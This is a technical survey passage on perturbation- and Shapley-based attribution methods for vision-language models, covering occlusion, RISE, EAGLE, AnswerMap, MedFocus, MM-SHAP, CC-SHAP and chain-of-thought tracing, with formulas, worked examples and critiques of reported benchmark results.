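Researchers check attention and gradient maps by hiding the regions they highlight. Other methods build the map itself by hiding parts of the image or showing parts of it alone. These methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to its output words, not its internal values, so they also work on closed models whose makers release those probabilities. They need more compute because every altered image requires another run of the model.

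### Occlusion and RISE

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus applied to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If $x^{(-j)}$ is the image with position $j$ covered, the score of that position is the drop in the probability of the output $y$:

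$$s_j = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x^{(-j)})$$

In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photo of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. For a VLM, $y$ is an answer word or a whole response, and the question stays the same in every run. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for the intact image and one for each covered cell.

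RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many places at once, at random:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset. The mask now has soft edges, which fall in different places each time.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the model and record the probability of the output.
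4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the masks, weighting each one by the probability it produced.

With $N$ masks $M_i$ and a model output $f$, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

If we ignore the masks' soft edges, a pixel's RISE score is the mean prediction over all masks that leave it visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows. The masks use a coarse grid because hiding single pixels independently can make a classifier's output change erratically, and because there are far too many such masks to sample well. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another. On the second classifier, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, compared with 0.142 for a sliding square (lower is better), and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.662 (higher is better).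 Some RISE maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

The same paper extends RISE to captions. The target is the probability of the next word, given the masked image and a fixed beginning of the sentence. The user can choose any word, including one the model didn't write. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", the paper shows maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", which isn't in the caption.

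### Two identical signs

Suppose a photo shows two identical road signs reading "Exit 12", and a model answers "12" when asked which exit this is. The probability of "12" might depend on the signs as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Visible | Probability of "12" |
|---|---|
| Both signs | 0.95 |
| Left sign only | 0.95 |
| Right sign only | 0.95 |
| Neither sign | 0.05 |

Occlusion gives each sign a score of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, the same as a patch of sky, even though either sign is sufficient for the answer. Neither sign is necessary by itself, but at least one of them must be visible. When the question is whether two mugs match, both mugs are necessary, so neither is sufficient alone.

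RISE works better on the signs. The mean probability over masks that show the left sign is 0.95. Of the masks that show a given patch of sky, three quarters also show at least one sign, so the patch's mean is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. With only one sign in the photo, the sky would score 0.50. The second sign therefore halves the contrast between sign and sky, from 0.45 to 0.225.

Neither map can show that one sign would be enough. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) makes this criticism of hiding methods in general: they test the model by intervening on the image, but usually reduce the results to one score per region.

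Redundant visual evidence also makes hiding regions a weaker test of whether a model is guessing. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) greys out the regions with the most attention and treats a small drop in the probability of the same word as more consistent with reliance on the language prior. But the drop would also be small if another cue for the word were still visible.

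### EAGLE

EAGLE searches for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, designed it for models that write sentences, and the user chooses which output tokens to explain. The method first divides the image into a set $V$ of irregular patches of similar colour, 64 in the main setting. For a subset $S$ and chosen token positions $T$, it computes

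$$F(S) = \sum_{t\in T} p(y_t \mid S, q, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t\in T}\bigl(1 - p(y_t \mid V\setminus S, q, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first sum, the insight score, is high if the chosen tokens stay probable when only $S$ is visible, and the second, the necessity score, is high if they become improbable when $S$ is missing. Trying every subset would take too long, so EAGLE starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ the most. With 64 regions, it scores 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 subsets.

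In the photo of the exit signs, with each sign as one region, the left sign alone has an insight score of 0.95 and a necessity score of 0.05, for a total of 1.00. A patch of sky scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. EAGLE picks one sign first because of its insight score, since the necessity score is the same for every region at this step. Adding the other sign then raises $F$ to 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, because the rest of the image no longer contains a sign, while adding sky leaves it at 1.00. Both signs therefore rank at the top.

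Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with two gradient-based methods on four models. The table shows EAGLE's improvement over the better of the two, as a range across models. A token is "sensitive" if masking the whole image changes its score by more than 0.2.

| Task and tokens scored | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning, all tokens | 13–25% | 9–19% |
| Question answering, all tokens | 3–9% | 3–5% |
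| Captioning, sensitive tokens | 30–46% | 17–30% |
| Question answering, sensitive tokens | 12–30% | 5–13% |

The gains are clearly smaller for question answering. This is hard to see from the paper's opening summary, which gives average insertion gains of 20.0% across all tokens for captioning and 20.6% across only the sensitive tokens for question answering.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the output in question answering to reasoning and language priors rather than to the image. A response to "Is the shark's belly visible?" may repeat most of the question, and those words stay probable whatever happens to the image. The raw scores fit this explanation. With EAGLE's maps, LLaVA-1.5's insertion and deletion areas were 0.597 and 0.455 for captions, but 0.796 and 0.747 for answers. When the two areas are that close, the probability of the response barely depends on which regions are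 visible, so no map can do much better than another. Restricting the score to sensitive tokens narrows the gap between the tasks but doesn't close it.

EAGLE also has an advantage on these tests because its two scores measure nearly the same things as insertion and deletion. In an ablation on captions, each score alone nearly matched the combination on its corresponding test. The insight score alone gave an insertion area of 0.698 and a deletion area of 0.525, the necessity score alone gave 0.618 and 0.461, and the two together gave 0.701 and 0.460. Object boxes provide a more independent test. EAGLE's highest-scored point for an object word fell inside the object's box 78 to 81% of the time, compared with 18 to 58% for token activation maps (TAM). But this measures agreement with human annotators, which a faithful map doesn't always need. The search is also slow, taking 177 to 804 seconds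 to map a whole response, compared with 12 to 63 seconds for the gradient methods.

### Removing the traces of earlier words

TAM subtracts an estimate of the traces that earlier words leave in a word's map. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* refines this approach with a method called ERCR. Without hiding any part of the image, ERCR scores the image tokens as TAM does, but at three image sizes, and averages the results so that the map depends less on where the patch boundaries fall.

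ERCR then makes a map for every earlier token and combines them into one context map $C$. It gives more weight to tokens whose list of likely words overlaps less with the target word's list, since their maps are less likely to contain the target's own evidence. Finally, it subtracts as much of $C$ as best fits the target's map $A$:

$$A' = \left[A - \beta C\right]^{+}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle A, C\rangle}{\langle C, C\rangle}$$

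This removes a spatial pattern that the target shares with earlier words. It doesn't measure how probable the earlier text alone makes the target.

On Qwen2-VL-2B, ERCR raised TAM's combined localisation score from 39.1 to 44.5 on COCO captions and from 30.8 to 37.2 on GranDf, another captioning dataset. The combined score rewards maps that match object outlines for object words and highlight little for function words. Most of the gain on COCO came from function words, where the score rose from 68.4 to 91.6, while the overlap for object words rose only from 27.4 to 29.4. Some of the function-word gain may not reflect more accurate maps, since the map for "a" in "a horse" can correctly highlight the horse.

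The deletion results are better evidence of faithfulness. With the response fixed, removing the 10% of the image that each map ranked highest lowered the log-probability of object words by 1.21 for ERCR and 0.94 for TAM. The subtraction also removes relevant weight when two words depend on the same part of the image. For object words, it removed 83% of the map's weight outside the object but kept only 42% of the weight inside it.

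### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* (September 2026) shows the model parts of the image instead of removing them. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal strips and $K$ vertical strips, shows each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in the query is present, yes or no. It ignores the written reply and uses the scores $z$ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

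Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's score. If the row containing a mug gets 0.9 and the column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column that gets 0.1 scores 0.09. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it took 0.4 seconds instead of 1.8.

The model judges each strip on its own, so the map measures sufficiency. Both exit signs would score highly, but if they were in different rows and columns, so would the two empty cells where one sign's row crosses the other's column. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this flaw, which comes from multiplying row scores by column scores. A variant multiplies maps from a 3 by 3 and a 5 by 5 grid, also using 16 queries. Its wider strips show more context, which helps because the model can't judge very thin strips. With 40 strips in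 each direction, agreement with the model's own pointing almost disappeared.

The paper tests maps in two ways. The agreement test asks the model to point at an object and checks whether the map is high there. Its AUC is the chance that the map ranks the cell containing the point above a random cell. The deletion test greys out the map's top eight cells out of 64, asks the question again, and counts how many correct answers change. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with agreement measured on 800 descriptions of objects in photographs:

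| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Changed answers, TextVQA | Changed answers, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 3 and 5 strips | 0.853 | 52.3% | – |
| AnswerMap, 8 strips | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

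TextVQA questions are about text in images, and GQA questions are about objects and relations. Two further controls in the agreement test kept the model's point fixed but made the map from a different image. A blank image gave an AUC of exactly 0.500, and an image from another example gave 0.475, so the wording of the query didn't reveal the location.

AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the deletion test is less secure. On two larger Qwen models and on InternVL3.5-8B, AnswerMap changed 51.1%, 45.8% and 50.4% of correct TextVQA answers, compared with 50.3%, 45.0% and 50.0% for occlusion. With 400 questions, gaps of less than a point mean little. On those models, AnswerMap's main benefit in this test is that it needs a quarter as many queries as occlusion.

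### Whether a strip can explain the answer

The model saw the whole image when it gave its original answer, but AnswerMap shows it only a strip and asks a different, yes-or-no question. For TextVQA, AnswerMap puts the benchmark's question into the yes-or-no prompt unchanged, so the model has to decide whether something like "What does the sign say?" is "present" in the strip. The resulting map shows where the model can recognise relevant content, but the model may have based its original answer on something else.

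If a model answers "blue" because the user wrote "I think it's blue", AnswerMap would still highlight the mug, because the strips through it contain a mug. *AnswerMap* argues that its map is guaranteed to depend on the image, since the language prior affects every strip alike. That claim is reasonable for the map, but it doesn't extend to an answer the model produced separately.

The agreement test can't settle the matter either, because pointing at an object and finding it in strips of the image are two versions of the same task. A map from an unrelated object detector would probably also agree with the model's pointing.

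Deletion does involve the original question, but a changed answer doesn't always show that the original answer depended on the deleted region. The paper separated correct TextVQA answers that changed when the whole image was deleted from those that didn't. Deleting AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the first group, but also 22.0% of the second, where the model could answer correctly with no image at all. Deleting a random region changed only 2.4% of the second group. In the second group, the partly greyed image may have pushed the model towards a new answer. The map's peak value also failed to distinguish the two groups (AUC 0.49).

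The map can still help the model answer better. With a close-up of the highlighted region added to its input, the model corrected 50% of its 42 wrong answers, compared with 38% for a random close-up. The added close-up also made some right answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

### Chest X-rays with a verified region

It is hard to score attribution maps without knowing which region the model really used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, addressed this by keeping only cases where they could verify that a region mattered. They started with X-rays on which experts had marked abnormal findings, and asked whether there was evidence of each finding. Each case had to pass three checks:

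1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer changes when an image-editing model repaints the marked region to remove the finding.
3. The answer stays the same when the editing model repaints everything outside the region.

Only 1.4 to 20.3% of questions passed all three checks, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model reasoned before answering. In one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of questions correctly without reasoning, but only 3% passed. MedGemma-4B, a version trained on medical data, answered 58% correctly, and 20% passed. All the questions concern findings that experts had marked, so the correct answer is always "yes", and a model that tends to answer "yes" will look accurate. A question can also fail the checks if the edit leaves traces of the finding.

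Xiong and colleagues then scored 11 existing attribution methods by the intersection over union (IoU) of their maps and the verified regions, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. None did well on the 1,880 cases without reasoning. Occlusion averaged 20%, or 26% with a tuned cut-off for what counts as highlighted. Tuned maps from a selected attention head reached 25%.

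One gradient-based method covered almost 100% of every verified region, but only because it highlighted nearly the whole image. It averaged about 26% over all the cases, so the tuned maps did no better than a box around the entire X-ray.

However, the settings for the hiding methods were unfavourable. Occlusion covered patches of 8 by 8 pixels in images 224 pixels wide, or 1/784 of the image at a time. Hiding such a small part of a lung will often change nothing because the neighbouring patches show the same abnormality, as with the two signs. RISE used 64 masks per image instead of thousands.

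Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, hides whole anatomical regions, such as a lung or the outline of the heart, and some pairs of regions. It picks the region or pair that lowers the probability of the response the most when hidden. It averaged 38%. Its lead was largest on ImaGenome, the dataset that supplied its list of regions, where it scored 54% and the next best method scored 39%. On VinDr-CXR it scored 15% and occlusion scored 14%.

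This benchmark can also lower a map's score for correctly including evidence outside the marked region. Its checks establish that the region was necessary, but the model may have used other evidence as well. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Unnatural images and fixed responses

Masking part of an image hides its content but also adds a visible shape. Chen and colleagues used EAGLE to find the regions behind wrong answers, then blacked out those regions. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL had failed to detect a truck. With part of the photo blacked out, it answered correctly but described the truck as partly hidden by a black shape that "appears to be edited into the photo".

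Realistic repainting worked less well than black boxes in the X-ray study. MedFocus scored 38% with black boxes and 32% when the editing model repainted the same boxes as healthy tissue, possibly because repainting leaves the rest of the anatomy in place and so changes the model's output less. To check that the black boxes weren't simply confusing the model, Xiong and colleagues also blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere. The mean probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with the other box hidden. Box size therefore doesn't explain the gap, but some gap was to be expected because MedFocus had selected the region that lowered the probability most when hidden.

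Most of these methods score a fixed response instead of letting the model answer again. *DocAttriBench* (2026), for example, masks one region of a document at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. Xiong and colleagues give good reasons for this choice: it isolates the effect on the output the model produced, avoids random variation between responses, and takes a single pass per region. It also detects a fall in the answer's probability from, say, 0.95 to 0.55, when the model may well give the same answer if asked again. But this scoring doesn't show what the model would have said instead, such as "tennis ball" when the dog's face is covered.

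Fixed responses also make long outputs hard to compare with short ones. MedFocus adds up the drops in log-probability over all tokens and treats a region as relevant if the total exceeds about 0.29. The probability of a one-word answer has to fall noticeably to reach that total, but a chain of 100 tokens reaches it with an average drop of 0.003 per token. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus failed to identify a relevant region much less often when models reasoned step by step. They suggested that reasoning makes models engage more consistently with the anatomy, but the length of the responses could produce the same result.

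## Dividing credit between the image and the text

An attribution map of the image ranks regions against each other, but it doesn't show how much of the answer came from the image rather than the text. Removing each input in turn isn't enough to measure this, because the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present. Shapley values divide such joint effects between the inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them into game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

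### Two players

Suppose a model answers "blue" when asked the color of the mug in a kitchen photo. A researcher runs the model with both the photo and the question, with each alone, and with neither, and records how much the natural log-probability of "blue" falls when inputs are removed.

| Input | Loss in log-probability | Probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0 | 0.90 |
| Text only | 2 | 0.12 |
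| Image only | 5 | 0.006 |
| Neither | 6 | 0.002 |

An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of adding the inputs. If the text comes first, it adds 5 and the image then adds 6 − 5 = 1. If the image comes first, it adds 2 and the text then adds 6 − 2 = 4. The image therefore gets 1.5 and the text 4.5, which add up to the full 6. Yuan and colleagues use this two-player split to put their image and text scores on one scale.

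For $N$ inputs, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(B_{\pi,i})\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all $N!$ orders $\pi$ of the inputs. $B_{\pi,i}$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v$ maps a set of inputs to the model's output when the model receives only those inputs. Shapley values handle redundant evidence better than occlusion does. In the photo with two identical exit signs, occlusion gave each sign a score of 0. The Shapley value of each sign is 0.45, half of the 0.90 that the two signs together add to the model's output.

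With 36 image patches and 36 text tokens, there are 2^72 subsets, or about 5 × 10^21. That is too many to evaluate, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of subsets.

### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on each modality. They wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy, because accuracy stays the same when a model is wrong both with and without the image, even if the model used the image and misread it. Their first version covered six older image-text models. CLIP relied on the two modalities roughly equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and the ALBEF models relied more on the text.

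Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extended the method to models that write several tokens:

1. For each output token $t$, estimate the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of every input token $j$, using the probability of the output token as $v$.
2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values for that output token: $r_j^t = \phi_j^t / \sum_i |\phi_i^t|$.
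3. Average over the $T$ output tokens: $c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$.
4. Add up the absolute values for the text tokens and for the image tokens, and compute the text's share:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|c_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|c_j| + \sum_{j\in\text{image}}|c_j|}$$

Suppose the answer is "light blue" and there are only three inputs.

| | Mug patch | Wall patch | Question |
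|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for "light" | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ratio for "blue" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The text share is 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. The wall contributes zero because it made "blue" more likely and "light" less likely, and the method averages these effects before taking absolute values. If it took absolute values first, the text share would be 60%. Contributions have more chances to cancel in a long explanation than in a one-word answer, which makes the two harder to compare.

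### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, had already used the same averaged ratios to compare a text model's answer with its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, is the cosine similarity between the input contributions behind the answer, $c^A$, and those behind the explanation, $c^E$:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^A\,c_j^E}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^E)^2}}$$

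CC-SHAP is 1 if the two patterns match and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the contributions to an explanation of "light blue" are 0.6 for the mug, 0 for the wall and 0.3 for the question. The text share is 67% for the answer and only 33% for the explanation, but CC-SHAP is still 0.8. The score is negative only if some inputs make the answer more likely and the explanation less likely, or the reverse, so a shift of emphasis from text to image can't make it negative by itself.

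Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency and argue that it is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If the hint "I think it's blue" drives both the answer and a description of the mug that never mentions the hint, CC-SHAP will be high but the explanation will still be unfaithful.

A high CC-SHAP score may not even be necessary for faithfulness. Suppose a kettle hides a mug, and a model asked for the mug's color answers "white" but explains that this is a guess. The words "I cannot make out the mug" in its explanation depend on the image, while the answer "white" depends on the question and the language prior. CC-SHAP could therefore be low even though the explanation is faithful.

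Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP and other metrics on two text models. They edited each model's knowledge so that it would give the same answer for a different reason. For example, if the edit makes Rihanna a researcher, the explanation for answering that she is not a singer should be that she is a researcher, not that she is a lawyer. They then measured how often each metric scored the explanation that matched the edit higher than the one that did not. For chains of thought, CC-SHAP did so 49% to 60% of the time in six of eight tests (chance is 50%). The other two results, 32% and 94%, came from the task on which the edits worked least well. No metric consistently beat chance.

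### Four models from 2023 and 2024

The 2025 study covered four models with 7 billion parameters each: BakLLaVA (October 2023), LLaVA-NeXT in versions built on the language models Mistral and Vicuna (January 2024), and mPLUG-Owl3 (August 2024). It used 100 examples per dataset, since CC-SHAP took 7 to 25 minutes per example. On VQA the models answered questions freely. On VALSE they chose between a correct caption and one with a small error, such as a wrong count. These are the text shares:

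| Model | VQA: answer | VQA: explanation after the answer | VQA: chain of thought | VALSE: answer | VALSE: explanation after the answer | VALSE: chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 88% | 71% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | 96% | 85% | 75% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 87% | 85% | 84% |

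Parcalabescu and Frank report that the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations than for answers. The drop was larger for chains of thought, though this difference is clear only on VALSE and not on VQA. The chains were also poor. Reasoning step by step cut BakLLaVA's accuracy on VQA from 72% to 31%, and only mPLUG-Owl3 stayed close to its original score (86% and 84%).

They ask why a model would answer without relying much on the image and then use it to justify a decision already made. The image share could be larger in the explanation because naming the mug, its colour and its handle takes more visual information than writing "blue" or "A". This difference would be expected even if the model had made full use of the image when answering.

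For explanations written after the answer, average CC-SHAP on VALSE was between −0.06 and −0.04 for the three older models and 0.12 for mPLUG-Owl3. Scores this close to zero suggest that the two patterns of contributions are nearly unrelated rather than opposed. On VQA, BakLLaVA scored 0.22, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna 0.12 and mPLUG-Owl3 0.43, all higher than on VALSE, while LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral scored −0.07.

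Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these VLMs are less self-consistent than text-only models, but that comparison is weak because all the VLMs' multiple-choice scores fall within the range for text models in their 2023 paper. Those text models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35 on three text tasks.

The study also ran older tests that edit the input or the chain and check whether the answer changes. On free-form questions, cutting the chain short, replacing it with filler or adding a mistake gave 99 to 100% "faithful" chains, while paraphrasing the chain gave 0%. The results are this extreme because the tests count any new wording as a changed answer, which is scored as faithful in the first three tests and as unfaithful in the paraphrasing test. BakLLaVA, for instance, described a horse as "on the sidewalk" before an edit and at a "city intersection" after it.

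Multiple choice removes the wording problem but not the underlying problem. When LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose between captions of COCO photographs, shortening its chain of thought changed 36% of its answers, and so did replacing, corrupting or merely paraphrasing the chain. The tests seem to have measured how easily the answer changed, regardless of how the edit affected the chain's meaning.

### Whether a high text share means weak grounding

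A model may rely heavily on the image even when the text gets 90% of the credit. In the two-player example, the text got 75% of the credit, yet removing the image cut the probability of "blue" from 0.90 to 0.12. The text includes the question, and without the question a model is unlikely to write "blue", even if the mug is clearly visible. The text's share also depends on the unit of measurement. The example uses log-probabilities, while MM-SHAP uses probabilities, which would lower the text's share from 75% to 56%.

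Longer prompts add to the problem. In a multiple-choice test, the text also contains the options and the instruction to pick one. The model would be unlikely to write "A" without them, so attribution methods credit them for the format of the answer.

Because MM-SHAP uses absolute values, a patch that makes the answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. Sampling errors also add up instead of cancelling, which favours whichever modality has more patches or tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank try to keep the numbers even by cutting the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer. There are usually 36 patches, but the image's division depends on the length of the prompt.

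Video models show how much the number of players can matter. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treated each frame and each word as a player. They computed the video's share of the total, and also a share based on the average contribution per frame or word. These are results for 50 multiple-choice questions from EgoSchema, a set of first-person videos:

| Model | Frames | Video share, total | Video share, per frame or word | Accuracy with video | Accuracy without video |
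|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

The two shares rank the models in opposite orders. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 also each lost 26 points of accuracy without the video, although the video's total share was twice as high for one model as for the other.

The answer options received most of the text's credit on these questions, 56 to 71% of the total. Hiding the question itself raised LLaVA-Video's accuracy by 4 points. Pollard and Wray suggest that the models often pick the option that best fits the video, without needing the question. A model that does this would have a high text share but still depend on the video.

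### A signed score for newer models

The models in the 2025 study are now several generations old. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, tested nine models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, with a score that keeps the signs. They first record the model's answer distribution $p_{\text{text}}$ without the image. The value of a set of inputs $S$ is then how much closer it brings the model to that text-only answer:

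$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_{\varnothing}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $p_{\varnothing}$ is the distribution with neither image nor question. The instructions on how to answer stay in place throughout, so they earn no credit. The final score, language prior bias (LPB), combines the average Shapley value of the text players, $\bar\phi_T$, with that of the image players, $\bar\phi_V$:

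$$\mathrm{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \left[\ln\left(1+e^{-\bar\phi_V}\right) - \ln 2\right]$$

The bracket mainly gives the image credit for moving the answer away from the text-only one.

On VLind-Bench-LP, whose images contradict common sense, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. Much of this relationship is built into the test, because the questions have two options and the text-only answer tends to be the wrong one, so a correct answer has to be far from it. LPB predicted errors much less well on two ordinary benchmarks, where the language prior is often right. Its AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B was about 0.64 on both, compared with 0.835 for all nine models on VLind-Bench-LP.

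Average LPB was −0.36 for Qwen3-VL-8B and −0.02 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which would fit the newer model relying less on the language prior. But Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn that the scale differs between models. They also shrank the images for most models to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, which may have made those models rely on the prior more than they normally would. Because LPB isn't a share, it can't show whether the 85 to 97% share found in older models still holds.

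The same paper tested how much the choice of mask matters. On 100 questions for Qwen3-VL-4B, it compared six ways of removing inputs, including blocking attention to them, blurring them and painting them black. Depending on the method, the average score ranged from −0.33 to −0.61, and the average for wrong answers changed sign, from 0.18 to −0.15. The ranking of the questions barely changed, and its correlation with the main method's ranking was always at least 0.947. Dividing the image into 12 to about 71 players also left the ranking almost intact. Such scores are therefore better for comparing one model's answers with each other than for stating how much a model relies on text.

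### Removing most of the image tokens

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed image tokens at random before they reached the language model and measured accuracy on POPE, a common hallucination benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the image. Without 75% of the image tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy. With no image at all, every model fell to near chance, so the small loss doesn't show that VLMs hardly need the image.

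The image tokens are largely redundant, like the two exit signs. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, and a few tokens may be enough to recognise a dog. If any one of 100 tokens were enough, removing 75 would change nothing, but the Shapley values of all 100 would still add up to the image's full contribution. A model can therefore be robust to missing image tokens even when the image's share is large.

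Editing the image is more revealing. For POPE questions about objects that were present, the seven models originally said "yes" 93 to 99% of the time. When the object was blacked out along its exact outline, they still said "yes" 67 to 94% of the time, though the shape of the blacked-out area is a clue to what was there. When a black box covered the whole area, they said "yes" 44 to 84% of the time. On another benchmark, MME, the same masking lowered the range to 20 to 45%, so POPE's questions seem unusually easy to answer from the surroundings.

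Lan and colleagues also used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one. The six models in this test still said "yes" 27 to 63% of the time. Their preference for "yes" over "no" was weaker than with the original image but stronger than with no image, so part of it came from the rest of the scene. If a model reports a baseball glove because the photo shows a baseball game, much of the credit for the answer may belong to the image, but the answer is not grounded if the glove has been replaced.

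## Tracing evidence through the chain of thought

A VLM may write "blue mug" early in its chain of thought and later take the colour from those words instead of from the image patch that shows the mug. An attribution method that scores only direct contributions will then give the words a high score and the patch a score close to zero. These scores may be right about the last step, but they don't show where in the image the answer came from.

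*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem in a text model, Qwen3-8B, on a task that requires tracking a value through variable assignments scattered across a text. The researchers had placed the relevant tokens in the input themselves, so they knew which ones mattered. When the model reasoned before answering, over 90% of the credit for the answer went to the chain of thought, and the share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to 9%. These figures come from a single example, but the problem follows from how the models work, since each new word depends heavily on the words just before it.

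### Methods for text models

Information flow routes, a method from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treats a model's computation as a graph. Each node is a token's vector at one layer, and each edge is an operation that adds something to a vector, such as an attention head. If a vector $y$ is a sum of contributions, the score of one contribution $z$ is how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

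$$\mathrm{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\right)$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0), the two contributions score 3 and 1. Starting from the predicted word, the method works back through the layers and keeps only the edges that score above a threshold. It took 5 seconds on a standard test, compared with 8 minutes for a method that intervenes on the edges. But it explains only one predicted word at a time, and for a word at the end of a chain of thought, most of the routes lead back to earlier words in the chain.

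Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, uses the same proximity rule but continues past the chain. It attributes a whole span of words at once by adding up their vectors, which makes long outputs affordable. For 5,000 generated tokens it took under 20 seconds, while information flow routes took over 38 minutes. FlashTrace first attributes the answer to everything before it. The credit that lands on the chain then becomes a set of weights, and a second pass (a "hop") attributes the weighted chain to everything before it. If $w^{(k)}$ holds the input tokens' scores at hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit left on the chain, the final scores are

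$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\,\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose the first pass assigns 90% of the credit to the chain of thought and 10% to the input, and the next hop moves 30% of the chain's credit to the input. The input's total rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the other 0.63 stays on the chain unless there are more hops.

With one hop, FlashTrace placed 51 to 76% of the relevant input tokens in the top 10% on four variable-tracking tasks, compared with 17 to 23% for AttnLRP. The hop's contribution to this result is less clear. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the deletion area was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three (lower is better). A second metric, which also checks the size of the scores, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe the first hop as a significant improvement.

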